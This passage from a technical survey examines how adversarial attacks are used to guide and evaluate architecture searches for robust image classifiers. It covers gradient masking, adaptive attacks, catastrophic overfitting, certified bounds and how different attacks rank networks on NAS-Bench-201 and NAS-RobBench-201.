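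The number of steps is a whole number, so no gradient runs through that choice. Jia and colleagues use REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that raises the probability of sampled settings in proportion to the score they earned. Updating the strategy network as often as the classifier made training a ResNet-18 take 1,378 minutes, against 261 for ordinary adversarial training. One update for every 40 of the classifier took 365 minutes, about 40% more than ordinary training, and gave the best robustness. (Their text describes the ratio the other way round, which does not fit these times.)

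The strategy network used budgets from the whole range early in training and later settled on a few large ones. On CIFAR-10, LAS-AT raised the accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 51.7% to 53.6%. It added 0.8 points when combined with TRADES and 1.6 points when combined with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), two stronger training recipes. With AWP it also raised clean accuracy from 85.6% to 87.7%. Partly to test whether the gains came simply from training with budgets up to 15/255, Jia and colleagues gave random search and two automatic tuning methods the same range of settings. LAS-AT was more robust than all three under every attack. On ResNet-18, the look-ahead terms together added 0.8 points under AutoAttack.

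*A2*, by Xu, Zhu and colleagues, makes the choice of attack differentiable, much as DARTS does with architectures. Each attack step uses a chosen step size and one of seven methods, such as a sign step, a momentum step, random noise or doing nothing. Ten steps allow 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, sequences of methods. Attention scores each option by how well a learned vector for it matches a projection of the current gradient, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The attack samples one method, using the weights as probabilities, and takes a weighted average of the five step sizes. If the largest size is 8/255 and each of the others is a tenth of the one before, equal weights give a step of about 1.8/255.

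After each batch, one gradient step adjusts the attacker to raise the classifier's loss. The attacker adds little computation, since training a WideResNet-34-10 with AWP took 970 seconds per epoch with A2 and 920 without. Xu and colleagues also ran A2 against four trained networks. A2 with 20 steps lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 0.15 points more than PGD with 100 steps, so its main benefit is taking a fifth of the steps.

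Training with A2 raised the accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack by 0.8 to 2.0 points with four training recipes, including TRADES and AWP. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.0% to 48.4%, while clean accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Neither A2 nor LAS-AT used AutoAttack to guide its search, so gains under AutoAttack are better evidence of robustness than gains under the attack used in the search.

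The gains are small compared with those from a well-chosen baseline. Jia and colleagues compare against plain adversarial training that stops before the network overfits. It reaches 51.7% under AutoAttack, 3.3 points more than Xu and colleagues' baseline reaches with A2 added on the same type of network. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results on a smaller network, A2 raised the best accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.8% to 53.0%, while using the best epoch instead of the last raised accuracy by more than eight points with or without A2.

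## How tuning against one attack overstates robustness

Accuracy under an attack is never lower than accuracy under the worst allowed change to each input, and the gap varies from network to network. A search that scores candidates with a single attack can therefore raise its best score by finding either a network with fewer adversarial examples or one whose adversarial examples the attack misses.

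Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, called this gap a network's obscurity to the attack. They defined it through losses. For accuracy it comes to

$$\text{measured accuracy} = \text{true accuracy} + \text{shortfall}$$

True accuracy here means accuracy under the worst allowed change, and the shortfall is the share of test pictures that have an adversarial example the attack failed to find. Testing on more pictures does not shrink the shortfall, because a weak attack always makes accuracy look too high, whereas ordinary test error is as likely to come out too high as too low.

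### The selection effect

Suppose a search scores 1,000 candidates. Their true accuracies average 45% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the attack's shortfall averages 3 points with a standard deviation of 3. Both are independent and normally distributed, though a real shortfall cannot be negative. Measured accuracy then averages 48%, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 points. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's measured accuracy averages about 59.7%.

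The variances are 4 for true accuracy and 9 for the attack's shortfall, so on average 4/13 of the winner's 11.7-point lead over the average candidate comes from higher true accuracy and the rest from a larger shortfall. The winner's true accuracy is about 48.6%. The attack overstates its accuracy by about 11 points, compared with 3 points for the average candidate.

The next table repeats the calculation with other shortfalls.

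| Shortfall across the candidates (points) | Winner's measured accuracy | Winner's true accuracy | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ± 3 | 59.7 | 48.6 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 ± 0.5 (a strong attack) | 52.2 | 51.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 for every candidate | 54.5 | 51.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 ± 3, correlation of −0.5 with true accuracy | 56.6 | 46.2 | 10.4 |
| 3 ± 3, exponential instead of normal | 68.1 | 46.3 | 21.8 |

If an attack misses the same 3 points on every candidate, the search still picks the best network, so the damage comes from how much the shortfall varies between candidates, not from its average. The last two rows are worrying. True robustness and the shortfall are negatively correlated when an architecture that defeats the attack also weakens its own adversarial training, and at a correlation of −2/3 the search would do no better than picking at random. In the exponential case, most candidates have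 a small shortfall and a few have a very large one, and the search finds those few.

The gap between accuracy under a weaker attack and a stronger one may vary little among ordinary adversarially trained networks. On the seven networks that Ou and colleagues compared, accuracy was 2.8 to 4.2 points higher under 20-step PGD than under AutoAttack, and the standard deviation of this gap was 0.4. But those networks had already been selected by a search and published, and the gap may vary more among the candidates within a search. There are also large outliers, such as ABanditNAS and the adversarial interpolation defence, which lost about 65 and 25 points respectively under a stronger attack.

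Brooks and colleagues encountered this effect while comparing ways to train a VGG-16, an older CNN, on CIFAR-10. They tuned settings such as the learning rate and, for each training method, reported the model with the highest accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, one of AutoAttack's four parts. The best of these models scored 49.26% under that attack at 8/255, but only 0.13% under the whole of AutoAttack. A model trained with another method, DyART, scored 33.52% under the single attack and 33.24% under AutoAttack. Choosing between the two by the single attack would have favored a model with almost no robustness over one that withstands AutoAttack on a third of the images.

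The training loss probably explains the collapse. Both methods enlarge the margin in pixel space, which is the distance from a picture to the nearest point where the label flips. The simpler method estimates this distance as the gap between two logits divided by the size of that gap's gradient, and treats the divisor as a constant during training. Training can therefore raise the estimate only by widening the gap between the logits, which shrinks the gradient available to a cross-entropy attack without moving the point where the label flips. Brooks and colleagues still count the simpler method as an improvement in robustness, but the AutoAttack results give that little support.

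Sampling error adds to the selection effect. With 500 test pictures, the standard error is about 2.2 points. If this error were independent for each candidate, even the candidate chosen using the strong attack would score 55.3% with a true robust accuracy of 49.3%. Candidates scored on the same pictures share some of the error, so the real effect is smaller, but the final test should still use pictures that were not used in the search.

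Running a strong attack on every candidate takes a lot of computation, but most of the benefit comes from running it on only the top candidates. In the first case in the table, retesting the top 50 with the strong attack and choosing again gives a network with a true accuracy of about 51%, if the two attacks' shortfalls are unrelated. Retesting only the winner corrects the reported number, but the search still ends with a network whose true accuracy is 48.6%.

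### How gradients mislead an attack

The largest shortfalls come from gradient masking, where a network still has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine papers claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, but none proved it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly.

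A defense can seem more robust than it is when it includes a processing step without a useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Adding 0.031 (about 8/255) gives 0.691, which has the same encoding, so the gradient is zero. The same change to 0.68 would pass 0.7 and add a seventh one. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they ran the network but replaced it with a ramp-shaped function when they computed the gradient, a technique called BPDA. With a perturbation budget of 0.031, accuracy without adversarial training was 50% under the attack in the thermometer encoding paper and 0% under theirs.

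Randomness in a defence can also lead to overstated robustness. One ImageNet defence enlarges each image by a small random amount and pads it at random before classifying it. Its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of random patterns and measured 32.8% accuracy. Such an attack fits those patterns and fails on new ones. When Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random draws at every step, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), accuracy fell to 0.0%.

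Gradients can also vanish or explode in a very long computation. PixelDefend runs a picture through a generative model that moves it towards more typical pictures, and differentiating through this step is impractical. Athalye and colleagues computed gradients as though the step did nothing, and their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 9%. The one defence they only partly broke was Defense-GAN, which applies a similar idea to handwritten digits. Their attack on it worked 45% of the time.

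Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions without using gradients. Their attack, SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), randomly shifts every pixel value slightly up or down, compares the resulting loss with the loss after the opposite shift, and averages the slopes over many random patterns. Because the two measurements are some distance apart, the attack can detect jumps in the loss that an exact gradient misses. It reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to below 10%, and that of a denoising defence for ImageNet from 75% to 0%, but it did not bring Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network appreciably below the 47% already known.

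By 2020, most papers on new defences included an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested 13 such defences, 12 for images and one for speech, and got around all of them. The next table gives percentage accuracies for some of the image classifiers, with a budget of about 8/255 (0.01 for ensemble diversity).

| Defence | What it changes | Earlier evaluation | Adaptive attack |
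|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Activation function | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines many yes/no classifiers | 57 | under 5 |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ | 48.4 | 0 |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Training loss | 24 | under 0.5 |
| Mixup inference | Blends the input with other pictures | about 57 | 43.9 |
| ME-Net, standard training | Drops and reconstructs pixels | 35 | 15 |
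| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Drops and reconstructs pixels | 50 | 32 |

Most of the defences did not improve on the underlying network. The classifier used with mixup inference, for example, already had 42.5% accuracy without the blending. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They sent their results to the designers of all 13 defences. Twelve groups acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one did not reply.

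Masked gradients can also reduce true robustness, because adversarial training learns only from the examples its own attack finds. Adversarial training with thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 80% but only 30% under BPDA, while adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%. ME-Net's 32% is also below the 40% or more that the same ResNet-18 reaches through adversarial training alone. Both are real examples of the negative correlation in the selection table, because the weaker network had the higher measured accuracy.

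### Architecture choices that can hide gradients

The operations in a DARTS cell mostly give an attack usable gradients. Average pooling is linear, so its gradient is exact. Max pooling's gradient ignores all but the largest value in each window, and a small change may make another value the largest, but PGD recomputes the gradient after every step and can usually follow the switch. The "none" operation removes a connection's effect on the output along with its gradient, so the gradient of the remaining network is still correct. A network with few skip connections may have small gradients near its input, but an ℓ∞ attack uses only the gradient's sign, so small gradients don't weaken it unless they are rounded to zero.

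Large logits cause this rounding in the cross-entropy gradient, so two architectures with the same decision boundary can score differently under PGD if one produces larger logits. The max-Mahalanobis network is an extreme case, with its highest logit near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing its logits by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues broke it by dropping cross-entropy and pushing the network's internal features directly towards the reference point of each wrong class.

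Searches that also choose the activation function, as NERO-Net does, face a larger risk. One such function, k-winners-take-all, keeps the largest outputs of a layer, here the top 10%, and sets the others to zero. Its inventors chose it because it destroys useful gradients. Changing the input by less than 0.1% can bring in a different set of winners and make the loss jump, so the gradient is informative only in a tiny region around the current picture. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, it found adversarial examples only by luck. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture at each of 100 steps, which lowered accuracy to the 0.16% in the table. A search guided by PGD would probably choose such a function if it were among the options.

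### Catastrophic overfitting

Training every candidate with multi-step PGD takes so much computation that single-step FGSM is an attractive substitute, but FGSM training sometimes fails abruptly. *Fast is better than free* (2020) introduced the term "catastrophic overfitting" for a sudden drop in accuracy under PGD to 0%, even on the training images. The paper lists several triggers, including a step that is too large, starting each attack from the unchanged image, and some learning-rate schedules and training lengths.

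Accuracy under FGSM can rise while a network loses its robustness to stronger attacks. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) followed a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Around epoch 13, accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed while accuracy under FGSM jumped. Both changes appeared on test pictures as well as training pictures, so the network had overfitted to the attack rather than to the training data. The same thing happened with a one-step version of another attack, DeepFool, so the problem is not unique to FGSM.

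A toy example shows how both numbers can be right. Let s be the distance moved along the attack direction, as a fraction of the budget, and suppose the correct label's margin over the next one is

$$m(s) = 1 - 6s + 6s^2$$

The margin is 1 at the original picture and falls at first as s, the fraction of the budget used, grows, so the gradient gives the attack the right direction. FGSM moves the full distance to s = 1, where the margin is 1 again and the label is still correct. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget reaches s = 0.25 on its first step, where the margin is −0.125 and the label flips. Training on FGSM examples never includes the points in between, where the margin dips.

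A search that trains and scores its candidates with FGSM would put collapsed networks at the top of its ranking. A small test with PGD catches the problem. *Fast is better than free* measures PGD accuracy on a small batch of training pictures and stops training if that accuracy collapses. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) runs a similar check every 20 batches and, if it finds overfitting, uses PGD training for the next 20. These switches are rare enough to add little computation.

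Another remedy is to improve the starting point of the single step. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021), FGSM training from random starting points collapsed after about epoch 70. With learned starting points, test accuracy under ten-step PGD was 52.8%, compared with 53.3% for full PGD training, and training took a third of the time. Another fast method that avoided the collapse reached only 48.2%, so a network can avoid catastrophic overfitting and still be clearly less robust.

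### Checks for a weak attack

A few inexpensive tests can expose an attack that is failing. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack is probably stuck.
- An attack without gradients beats one that uses them. Adversarial examples made on a separate adversarially trained network reduced thermometer encoding to 67%, while the direct attack in the original paper left 80%.
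- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some pictures. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture the same shade of grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. The error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% there.
- Random changes succeed where gradients fail. Tramèr and colleagues brought a generative classifier of digits below 50% with a few thousand random tries per picture.
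- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful. In the toy example, FGSM succeeds with half the budget and fails with all of it.

An evaluation needs to check that its attack has converged, but even a converged attack can overstate robustness. Tramèr and colleagues' work on the ensemble-diversity defence shows both problems. The original evaluation used ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, and reported 48.4% accuracy. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Using 50 steps reduced it to 20% and 250 steps to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Restarting from three random points reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, then reduced accuracy to 5% in one run and to 0% when repeated.

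The mixup defence kept about 57% accuracy under its designers' adaptive attack and 63.4% under an attack that ignored the defence. An attacker who knows the defence should normally do much better than one who does not, so Tramèr and colleagues took the small difference as a sign of a poor adaptive attack. The designers' attack had averaged several finished adversarial examples, each from an attack that had failed. An attack that computed gradients through the defence's random blending at every step reduced accuracy to 43.9%.

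Some defences owe their apparent robustness to hidden gradients without showing the five signs. Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs might not cover every case, but later papers often treated them as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues against this practice, mainly using defences that add random noise inside the network. Passing every check is therefore only weak evidence for a result, though failing one is strong evidence against it.

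### A final test that the search has not seen

Researchers can split attacks the way they split data, using some for the search and keeping others for the final test. Athalye and colleagues compare running a last adaptive attack, made after the defence is complete, to evaluating a model on test data. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. Similarly, if someone runs AutoAttack on the winner of a search, dislikes the result, adjusts the search and repeats the process, AutoAttack has become part of the selection.

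AutoAttack is a good next step after the search, but its four attacks are fixed in advance, not adapted to the network under test. On a network defended with k-winners-take-all, for example, AutoAttack left 18.5% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues' attack left 0.16%. (The two groups may have tested different versions, since the originally reported accuracies they cite differ slightly.) An evaluator also has to add gradient averaging for a network with random components, or BPDA for one with steps that have no gradient.

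Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated", since no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. Yao and colleagues, who built the A³ attack search a year later, make a compatible claim. They automate only part of the work and leave inventing new techniques to experts. Their tool uses the network's implementation but not the training data or the training algorithm, which an expert would also have. An automated search is a sensible minimum for a searched architecture, and a manual attack is worth the effort when the search space contains unusual operations or a check fails.

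The advice has changed little since then. Brooks and colleagues (2025) recommend testing with an ensemble of strong attacks, because a network trained against PGD may fail under attacks it was not trained on, and they treat AutoAttack as the standard. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues had already observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly refute most papers proposing defences, and they attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluating security.

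To follow this advice, an architecture search can use a fast attack while searching, re-rank the leading candidates with AutoAttack, and then run the checks above. A new adaptive attack then tests both the winner and the baseline on fresh images. The baseline needs the same effort, because attacking only one of them harder would bias the comparison.

### Certified accuracy as a lower bound

True accuracy on the test pictures is at most the lowest accuracy that any combination of attacks has reached, and all of these tests can only lower that upper bound. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, defined as the share of test pictures for which a mathematical proof shows that the network returns the correct label under every change within the budget.

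Exact proofs of robustness take too much computation for most networks, so practical methods solve an easier problem that gives the attacker at least as much freedom. Suppose the margin is 0.5 + u − v, and two hidden units u and v both compute 1 + 10δ, where δ is the change to one pixel value. The two always cancel, so the margin stays at 0.5. A simple bound treats them separately. With a budget of 0.02, each lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the margin is at least 0.5 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.1, which proves that the label cannot flip. With a budget of 0.03, each lies between 0.7 and 1.3 and the bound is −0.1, so the proof fails even though the label still cannot flip.

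Uesato and colleagues point to training methods that tighten the bounds by keeping the easier problem close to the original one. Athalye and colleagues left two such defences out of their study because both came with proofs.

A weak attack cannot inflate the scores in a search guided by certified accuracy. If the search picks the highest of 1,000 certified scores, the winner's true robust accuracy on the scored pictures is at least that high. The search may still favour networks that are easy to verify over networks that are more robust. The certificates also need to cover the perturbation budget being tested. DSRNA's networks had an average certified distance of about 1.2/255 on CIFAR-10, so their certified accuracy at 8/255 would probably be close to zero, and attacks would be the only useful evidence.

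## Whether different attacks and measures rank architectures alike

A weak attack misleads a search only if it ranks the candidates differently from a stronger attack. Several studies have measured how often this happens, and their results differ widely.

### Rank correlation

Suppose a search has five candidates with these accuracies in per cent:

| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
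| A | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| B | 58 | 47 | 45 |
| C | 55 | 45 | 43 |
| D | 52 | 41 | 38 |
| E | 50 | 40 | 36 |

Spearman's coefficient compares each network's position in two rankings. With d for the difference in position and n for the number of networks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Network A drops two places between FGSM and PGD, and B and C each rise by one. The squared differences add up to 6, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Eight of the ten pairs of networks have the same order under both attacks and two (A with B, and A with C) have the opposite order, so Kendall's τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. PGD and AutoAttack rank the networks identically, so both coefficients are 1, although AutoAttack leaves every network two to four points lower. Kendall's coefficient is usually closer to zero than Spearman's on the same data, so the two are not directly comparable.

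Both coefficients depend on the whole ranking, but a search uses only the top. Here FGSM would select A, which has 41% accuracy under AutoAttack, instead of B, which has 45%. Spearman's coefficient would be 0.9 whether FGSM swapped just D and E or just the best two networks, but the search would pick the wrong network only in the second case.

### Searched and hand-designed networks

*On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) compared hand-designed networks (ResNets, DenseNets and VGG-16) with networks found by DARTS, P-DARTS, PC-DARTS and other searches that optimise clean accuracy. All the networks had standard training. The attack budget was 8/255, PGD ran for ten steps, and APGD had ten restarts. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Flowers-102, which has 8,189 photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage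 accuracy in each group. On ImageNet, a picture counts as correct if the true label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Dataset | Networks | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hand-designed | 50.1–53.5 | 20.0–26.2 | 18.6–24.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Searched | 51.7–66.1 | 3.2–11.1 | 4.2–9.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hand-designed | 17.1–22.9 | 4.3–7.4 | 3.8–6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Searched | 24.9–34.9 | 2.3–3.1 | 1.9–2.7 |
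| Flowers-102 | Hand-designed | 54.0–72.2 | 11.2–27.6 | 10.0–26.7 |
| Flowers-102 | Searched | 40.1–64.5 | 2.7–19.3 | 2.1–18.2 |
| ImageNet | Hand-designed | 32.8–61.9 | 1.6–10.5 | 19.6–27.2 |
| ImageNet | Searched | 47.9–59.6 | 2.9–6.5 | 19.6–22.3 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, most of the searched networks are more accurate than the hand-designed ones under FGSM, but all of them are less accurate than every hand-designed network under PGD. Computed from the individual accuracies, the Spearman correlation between the two attacks is −0.28 on CIFAR-10 and −0.67 on CIFAR-100. NSGA-Net has the highest FGSM accuracy of the nine CIFAR-100 networks and the lowest PGD accuracy. The correlation is 0.80 on Flowers-102 and 0.85 on ImageNet, and on each of these datasets the same network is the most accurate under both attacks.

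The reversal on CIFAR-10 is almost entirely between the searched and hand-designed networks. FGSM and PGD rank the five searched networks in exactly the same order. The two groups also differ in training, because Devaguptapu and colleagues used published weights or trained each network until it matched its published accuracy. The searched networks have about 97% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the hand-designed ones about 94%. Training recipes may therefore explain some of the reversal. Candidates within a search normally share a recipe, so the result is weaker evidence against FGSM-guided search than it first appears.

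Some of the PGD figures also look too high. NSGA-Net kept 11.1% accuracy here, whereas Valentim and colleagues found that a 20-step PGD attack at the same budget reduced a standard-trained NSGA-Net to 0%. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 kept 2.4% under PGD and 21.7% under APGD, which is normally the stronger attack. This is possibly because APGD counts an attack as successful once the top label is wrong, which can leave the true label among the top five. On the other three datasets, PGD and APGD gave the same ranking, except for one swap of neighbouring networks on CIFAR-100 and one on Flowers-102.

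Clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness in these experiments. Devaguptapu and colleagues also built networks from random DARTS cells, which averaged 14.5% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over four runs. The three networks that DARTS, P-DARTS and PC-DARTS selected from that kind of search space had clean accuracy about 1.5 points higher than the random networks, but scored between 7.1% and 9.8% under PGD.

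### Every network in one search space

Jung and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal training recipes by testing a complete search space, NAS-Bench-201, whose creators had trained every network in the same way. Each cell has four nodes and six connections, and each connection has one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection or nothing. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, of which 6,466 are distinct, since skip connections and missing connections make some cells equivalent. The networks had 200 epochs of standard training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which has 16×16 pixel images in 120 classes. Jung and colleagues attacked each network with FGSM, PGD, APGD and Square Attack at budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255.

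Measured by Kendall's coefficient, each attack ranked networks similarly at different budgets, while different attacks agreed less with each other. FGSM rankings also carried over from one dataset to another, but the rankings for the other attacks were nearly uncorrelated or even negatively correlated between datasets. Rankings on different kinds of corruption were mostly uncorrelated, so there is little reason to expect a search that scores candidates on snow, as A3D does, to find architectures that also resist blur. The Jacobian and Hessian measures agreed less with robust accuracy as the budget grew, and their agreement held up best under FGSM and worst under APGD.

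They also ran searches in this space, guided either by clean accuracy or by FGSM accuracy at a budget of 1/255. Local search did best. The table gives its average results over 100 runs on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The last row gives the highest accuracy any network in the space reaches in each column, so its values come from several networks.

| Search guided by | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
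| Clean accuracy | 94.7 | 64.0 | 41.2 | 18.7 |
| FGSM accuracy | 93.9 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 23.2 |
| Best possible | 94.7 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 54.0 |

The search guided by FGSM found a network within 0.2 points of the best FGSM accuracy, but 10.6 points below the best PGD accuracy and 30.8 points below the best APGD accuracy. This is the clearest measured case of a weak attack misleading a search. The search guided by clean accuracy did worse, ending another 4.4 points lower under APGD. The 30.8-point gap may overstate the practical loss, because the network with the best APGD accuracy could have much lower clean accuracy, which few engineers would accept.

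Architecture matters in this space even among networks with the same number of parameters. Jung and colleagues compared 408 networks with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions. Mean accuracy over all attacks and budgets ranged from 21% to about 40%. Most of the best 20 placed one convolution after the other, and none had a convolution directly from the cell's input to its output. The average includes budgets as small as 0.1/255, where accuracy is close to clean accuracy, so part of this range reflects differences in clean accuracy.

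### Scores from untrained networks

Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, used the same measurements to test zero-cost proxies, which are even faster scores computed from an untrained network, usually with one forward and one backward pass on a single batch of images. The proxy jacov measures how differently the network's output responds to changes in different images. Snip estimates how much the loss would change if some of the network's weights were removed. Simpler proxies count the parameters or the arithmetic operations.

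The rank correlation between the 15 proxies tested and robust accuracy was highest under FGSM, lower under PGD and lowest under APGD. For a given attack, the budget made little difference.

A single proxy gives little information about robustness, so Lukasik and colleagues also combined all 15 in a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on 80% of the architectures and measured its predictions on the rest with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. On CIFAR-10, the forest scored 0.97 for clean accuracy, 0.88 for FGSM at 1/255, and about 0.65 for PGD and APGD. Using only its most important proxy, it scored 0.84 for clean accuracy, 0.002 for APGD, and −0.31 for PGD, where it did worse than guessing the average.

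The pattern does not hold on ImageNet16-120, where the forest predicted accuracy under PGD (0.84) and APGD (0.87) better than under FGSM (0.65). The combined model learned from more than 5,000 networks that Jung and colleagues had already attacked, so a search in a new space would have to train and attack many networks before it could use such a model.

### The same networks after adversarial training

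The studies so far tested networks with standard training, but most robust networks are trained adversarially. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, trained all 6,466 architectures on adversarial examples from seven-step PGD at 8/255, using three random seeds on each of three datasets. The roughly 58,000 training runs took 107,000 GPU hours and produced the benchmark NAS-RobBench-201.

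Wu and colleagues compared their rankings with those of Jung and colleagues. The table shows how well each measure predicts the ranking by PGD accuracy after adversarial training. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255.

| Measure | Training | Spearman correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM accuracy | Adversarial | 0.998 |
| Clean accuracy | Adversarial | 0.985 |
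| Clean accuracy | Standard | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy | Standard | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy | Standard | 0.382 |

After adversarial training, the choice of measure hardly affects how the networks rank. After standard training, PGD, the stronger attack, is by far the worst predictor of robustness, and clean accuracy is the best. FGSM and PGD also rank the networks differently after standard training, with a correlation of 0.487.

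Wu and colleagues then ran searches of 150 benchmark queries each and averaged the results over 100 runs. Local search found networks with 47.8% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 when guided by clean accuracy, and 48.1% when guided by FGSM or PGD. The network with the highest average robust accuracy in the space has 48.2%. The search method mattered more than the measure guiding it. Random search reached 47.0% to 47.1% with the same three measures, while AdvRush reached 33.0% and the simpler version of DARTS reached 21.3%. Three methods that score untrained networks reached 47.1% or 47.2%, about the same as random search, and a fourth reached 37.9%.

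These search results are better evidence than the correlations, because a very high correlation can hide disagreement at the top. If two measures agree on every network except that one reverses the order of the best fraction f, Spearman's coefficient is about

$$\rho \approx 1 - 2f^3$$

For f = 0.1 this gives 0.998, the coefficient for FGSM and PGD. That coefficient could occur even if the order of the best 647 networks were completely reversed. Wu and colleagues observe that clean and robust rankings agree less near the top. This disagreement made little difference to the searches, because even the one guided by clean accuracy ended within half a point of the best network.

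They also ran AutoAttack, the usual reference test, on every network at 8/255. However, their tables of correlations and search results include only FGSM and PGD, so it is unclear from them whether the agreement extends to AutoAttack. They also checked the most robust network at each number of missing connections, from zero to four, for signs of gradient masking. On the network missing four of its six connections, Square Attack at 3/255 left 44.3% accuracy and PGD left 45.3%. The lower accuracy under Square Attack is a small reason for caution because it is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of gradient masking. The denser networks did not show it.

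Adversarial training also changed how the networks rank under corruptions. At the highest severity, accuracy on 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99 with PGD accuracy at 8/255. For contrast, the correlation was −0.57. Wu and colleagues conclude that searching these networks for adversarial robustness also gives robustness to corruptions. That holds for most of the corruptions, but the networks rank in nearly the same order by clean accuracy, so both kinds of robustness may simply reflect how well each architecture learns.

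### Why the results differ

Training explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks. Adversarial training trains every network to resist attacks of the size used in the test, so the remaining differences mostly reflect how much each architecture can learn. Adversarially trained networks also tend to have a loss that changes steadily within the attack budget, which makes a single FGSM step a fair substitute for many PGD steps. The best network in NAS-RobBench-201 has 53.7% accuracy under FGSM and 48.2% under PGD. Networks with standard training lack this protection, so FGSM and PGD can find quite different weaknesses in them.

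Multi-step attacks at 8/255 probably also push most standard-trained networks close to zero accuracy, though Jung and colleagues show these accuracies only as plots. In their search results, the networks that local search found using clean accuracy kept only 18.7% accuracy under APGD at 1/255, an eighth of that budget. If two networks with high clean accuracy score 0.1% and 0.2% under attack on 10,000 test pictures, they differ by only ten correctly classified pictures.

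Useless networks can rank higher than accurate ones. If a cell drops all six connections, nothing from the picture reaches the output, and the network gives every picture the same label. It scores 10% on CIFAR-10 before and after any attack, so by PGD accuracy it ranks above a network that scores 94% on clean images and 0.1% under PGD. This probably explains the 0.382 in the table, since FGSM leaves far more accuracy than PGD after standard training and gives a much more sensible ranking. Similarly low accuracy may explain the negative correlation for contrast, because Wu and colleagues report that their networks are no longer robust to contrast changes at the highest severity.

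Even at 1/255, where accuracies are well above zero, Jung and colleagues' searches guided by FGSM found networks whose accuracies under PGD and APGD were far below the best. A search that uses standard-trained candidates therefore needs an attack with several steps and a budget that keeps accuracies far enough above zero to tell the candidates apart.

The high agreement after adversarial training may also depend on the search space. NAS-Bench-201 contains many poor architectures with few convolutions, and almost any measure can separate these from good ones. Wu and colleagues report accuracies from about 40% to 70% under FGSM on CIFAR-10. It would be harder to rank only good candidates, whose accuracies lie within a few points of each other. The space also has a fixed layout, only five operations and no transformers. It therefore cannot show the reversals that Tang and colleagues found in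 RobustART, where transformers and CNNs can swap ranks when the attack or the budget changes.

More recent comparisons have looked mainly at training methods. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared a score based on FGSM and PGD with AutoAttack for several architectures and training methods. Both led to the same conclusions in nearly all set-ups. In two set-ups, robustness improved under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, and those differences were not statistically significant.

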